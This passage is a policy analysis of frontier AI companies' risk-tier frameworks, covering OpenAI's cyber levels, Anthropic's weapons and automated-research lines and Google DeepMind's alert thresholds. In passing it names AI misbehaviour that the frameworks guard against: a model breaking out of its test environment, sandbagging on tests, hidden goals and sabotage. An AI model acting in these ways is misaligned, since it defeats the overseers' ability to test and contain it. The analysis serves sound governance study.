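OpenAI has used two levels since April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. A Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help. The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels, but OpenAI kept only the two that have specific duties.

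OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also reduce the risk at that stage, even if it never plans to release the model. This makes sense for hazards that can arise without a release, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists what a High rating requires for each hazard. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs protection against theft and, before release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only protection against theft. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its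 safeguards for Critical models. The framework required the company to halt development until it had, which on paper made Critical close to a ban.

OpenAI's cybersecurity classification of its models rose from High to Critical in about seven months. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached that level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. On September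 1, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capability.

So the top level was much milder than a ban. OpenAI evidently judged its new safeguards good enough, and it restricted who could use the dangerous functions instead of withholding the whole model. That duty is divisible, because the company can add testers a few at a time. But OpenAI alone made the decision, at a time when a delay would have hurt the company badly.

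*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that OpenAI expects ordinary layers of safeguards to be enough for High models and probably for Critical ones. It also objects that the framework covers only harms that someone has named in advance and can measure. OpenAI lists other areas it is studying, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but these have no levels yet, and it has moved persuasion out of the framework. In general, grading hazards separately gives no warning when a model becomes more capable in a way that nobody has linked to a particular danger, whereas a composite score can still rise in that case.

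### Anthropic's two lines for weapons

Until February 2026, Anthropic used *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), packages of safeguards loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for ASL-3. Otherwise it needed stronger protection against theft and misuse.

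Version 3.0 replaced this ladder on February 24, 2026. The newest published version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a line, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and leaves open how a developer makes that argument. The name ASL-3 is now only a label for a set of protections.

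The policy has two lines for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2:

- *CB-1*: the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.
- *CB-2*: a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to develop a *new* weapon, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

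At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations on detecting the threat. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include, at CB-2, security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to withstand most routine attacks by the most capable state hackers.

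A developer that followed Anthropic's own plan would therefore face only a small jump in requirements at CB-2 and have little reason to hold back. The jump is much larger in the industry-wide version, but Anthropic does not promise to meet those requirements alone. Someone who thinks a CB-2 model could start a pandemic will probably find the company's own plan too weak.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible because a model can help a team a lot without replacing its scarcest expert. Most of the duties depend on this difference, but it is hard to design a test for it.

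### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 ended that commitment and the pledge to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

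This is a serious argument, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic has responded by promising to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, though it admits that it will often lack the information to know this. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks include similar reservations about competitors.

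*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, anticipates that some readers will be upset. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. On this view, the old pledge was never as firm as it looked. That is a fair reading of the text, but it is still harder for a company to change course when it has to break a public promise than when it has made none.

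thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange on this between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed the lost commitment to slow or stop among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions in the other direction, including support for California's SB 53, very strict filtering of biological questions and a delay to the Mythos model. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it chooses. The company has since used that freedom, but outsiders can't rely on a choice in the way they could rely on a rule.

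### A single line for automated research

Anthropic has a single line for AI research, with no lower level. A developer can cross it either by building models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by reaching "dramatic acceleration". The second means that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and that the trend seems likely to speed up further. The doubling is measured against the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

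Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as the compute available for experiments.

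Anthropic tracks the pace of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate, published on November 5, 2026, after an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were exaggerating, the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why the policy measures progress instead of productivity.

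The line is at 2 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement can't show which side of the line Anthropic is on. The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), thezvi notes that an estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the line.

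Anthropic took longer to reach that conclusion. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the line by then.

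Anthropic reported the change in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On November 2 it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the line. On November 10 it wrote that it had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a safety report on Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not consider to have met the line. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

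The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to act on expectations. Test results show how fast research went months ago, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

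### What changed after Anthropic crossed the line

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of important AI development, and have AI systems search those logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models systematically for hidden goals and to have an internal team meant to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward programme combined.

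Anthropic had done some of this before November. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal for its internal team as complete on October 6, at least for filters on chemical and biological weapons. Because the company had scheduled this work by date, it had less left to do when it reached the line, which makes the jump smaller. A law could copy this by requiring developers to prepare for a line while still well below it.

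The firmest duty is outside review. When a risk report covers a model above the line and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment. It is unclear whether this duty has begun, because the wording refers to a *model* that crosses the line and Anthropic named none in reaching its November decision. METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic had declared the line met.

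Other changes were not on the policy's list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and may lengthen Anthropic's own, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. A waiting period is an unusually good divisible duty for this hazard, because a regulator can lengthen it one day at a time and each day directly slows the use of models to improve later ones.

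Some critics think this kind of self-regulation is far too weak. The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI in a November 18 statement, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as its advantage over competitors.

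A line on speed also puts no limit on how capable models eventually become. Suppose a composite score normally rises by 10 points a year, so the line is set at 20 points a year. A company whose score rises by 19 points a year for three years gains 57 points without ever crossing the line. Staying under it would mean going a little slower, which many people worried about AI would welcome.

### An index without duties

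Anthropic also publishes a measure that would suit score bands much better. This is its estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that the model runs the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

No duty appears to depend on this figure. The July policy predates the figure's publication, and Anthropic attaches its duties for AI research only to full replacement of its researchers and to the doubled pace. But it writes that earlier or easier-to-measure lines "may be sensible", with milder versions of the same safeguards. With hypothetical lines at 10%, 25% and 50%, Anthropic would have crossed two in six months. It could have owed a report at the first and an outside review at the second, well before it declared the doubling line met.

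The index would need work before legal duties could be attached to it. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and a share of tasks doesn't measure how important those tasks were. A company could also lower its score by naming a person as leader of a project that Claude runs, which is the same trick as adding a button for people to click before each of an agent's actions. An outside auditor could catch some of this, but the score would be easier to manipulate than the pace of progress. Calvin included the 26% figure in his list of criticisms, and thezvi reports that Amodei considered it and the three items next to it, such as large purchases of compute, ordinary.

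### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind calls its lines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, most kinds of misuse have a single line, while AI research has two. The lower one covers models that have substantially sped up AI progress, and the higher one covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against model theft at the higher line. The company rewrote the framework twice in its first 16 months, so the details may have changed since.

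Below each line, Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold*, a test result which suggests that a model could reach the line before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the line. The company thought a revised model might reach the line within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

The alert creates a narrow band with a light duty to test more closely and prepare. Like the notice at 80% that a supporter of a single AGI line might add, it gives developers little reason to hold back. The main difference is that the company has to set the alert further below the line if models improve faster or if it tests less often.

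### When a company can't rule a level out

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it was. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. Under this practice, uncertainty about a model's capabilities no longer exempts the developer from applying stricter safeguards.

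Suppose a test is accurate to within 5 points and the line is at 80. A company that waits for proof that a model has reached the line applies the duties from a measured score of 85, while one that has to rule this out applies them from 75. The second rule covers more dangerous models but more harmless ones too. It also gives developers a reason to test more precisely, since a developer whose model scores 77 on a test accurate to within 2 points can show that it has no extra duties. Under the first rule, a less precise test benefits the developer because it raises the score at which the duties start.

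Companies find precaution easiest when the safeguards already exist, and their record at higher levels is mixed. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was Critical. Anthropic was more reluctant to apply its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its line at the time for automating the work of junior researchers. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, much like the one that would have been its main duty if the model had crossed the line.

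The doubling line is a clearer exception. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, which would have been enough to treat the line as met under a rule like the one OpenAI used for Astra. Anthropic declared the line met almost four months later.

### Safety margins

A safety margin sets the working threshold below the capability level a company considers dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin, meant to allow a sixfold increase in the scale of training between a worrying test result and the danger itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. It relied on observations and rough forecasts instead, and changed the policy accordingly. The later wording, "sufficiently far away", gave the company more freedom and made it harder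 for outsiders to check whether it had kept its promise.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2025 Oxford workshop proposed margins that match the likely error of the test and grow as the tiers get more severe. A company that wants a smaller margin near the top would need stronger evidence. For instance, lines at 40 and 80 might have margins of 2 and 6 points, so that duties begin at 38 and 74.

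I think this is right for hazards where an underestimate could be disastrous, especially because tests tend to show the least a model can do. But a margin doesn't remove the incentive to hold back. In the made-up developer example, a $200 million licence deterred companies over a range of 10 points. If the licence applies from 74 instead of 80, the range starts lower but is still 10 points wide. A light duty inside the margin, like the one that comes with Google DeepMind's alert, does more to reduce the jump.

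### Rewriting levels as models approach them

In March 2025, Anthropic created AI R&D-4 as the lower of two capability levels for AI research. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration of that research. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a version of the upper level, just as models were reaching the lower one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had described how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached AI R&D-4.

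Anthropic's upper line for weapons also changed. In March 2025 it covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised the line for new weapons, which it said made the line fit the threat more closely. Two weeks later it judged that Mythos 5 was below the revised line, CB-2, though the same document described the model as giving significant uplift to well-resourced actors. That description sounds closer to the 2025 wording than to the current one. Anthropic may have had good reason to revise the line, since a vague term like "uplift" was a poor basis for a decision, but given the timing, outsiders can't rule out that it moved the line to fit the model.

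Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated line for AI research. Three months later the company declared that line met, so rewriting a level does not always delay reaching it. Some changes have also made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Companies have good reasons to revise levels they wrote before anyone understood the models. A simple safeguard against abuse would be to apply a relaxed line only to models whose training starts after the change, and to publish each model's result under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic already publishes the differences between versions, so publishing both results would take it little extra work.

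### Tiers that depend on expected harm

The Oxford workshop brought together people from government, companies, universities and civil society. They mainly concluded that risk tiers should depend on expected harm, meaning how likely an accident or attack is and how much damage it would do. Caputo and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures. A 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of trivial harm might both be acceptable, while a 5% chance of serious harm and a 95% chance of trivial harm might not.

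A developer near such a line can add safeguards instead of weakening its model. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing serious harm and the line is at 1%. Two safeguards that each halve the risk would bring it down to 1% without making the model less capable. The workshop considered letting companies choose the cheapest combination of safeguards, with outside audits. It also considered having a regulator prescribe them, which might be better while the science is young or if officials don't trust the companies.

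A model could also move up a tier without changing. If someone publishes a new way around the safeguards, or a new terrorist group acquires the skills to use the model, the expected harm rises. Workshop participants therefore wanted developers to classify models repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing until well after release. Fixed capability lines miss such changes, but developers would find it much harder to plan for duties that depend on what strangers do.

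Nobody has reliable numbers for most of these risks. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing incident-reporting systems will record many of them. For hazards such as loss of control, they suggest tiers built around specific scenarios, with capability tests as the last resort. They also warn that an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier, whatever safeguards its developer adds, if attackers can remove them.

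Developers have the expertise to draw the lines, but the memo argues that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because competition pushes companies to cut corners most with their strongest models. The participants agreed that the existing division of responsibility between companies, governments and independent auditors was probably not the best available, but they did not settle on a better one.
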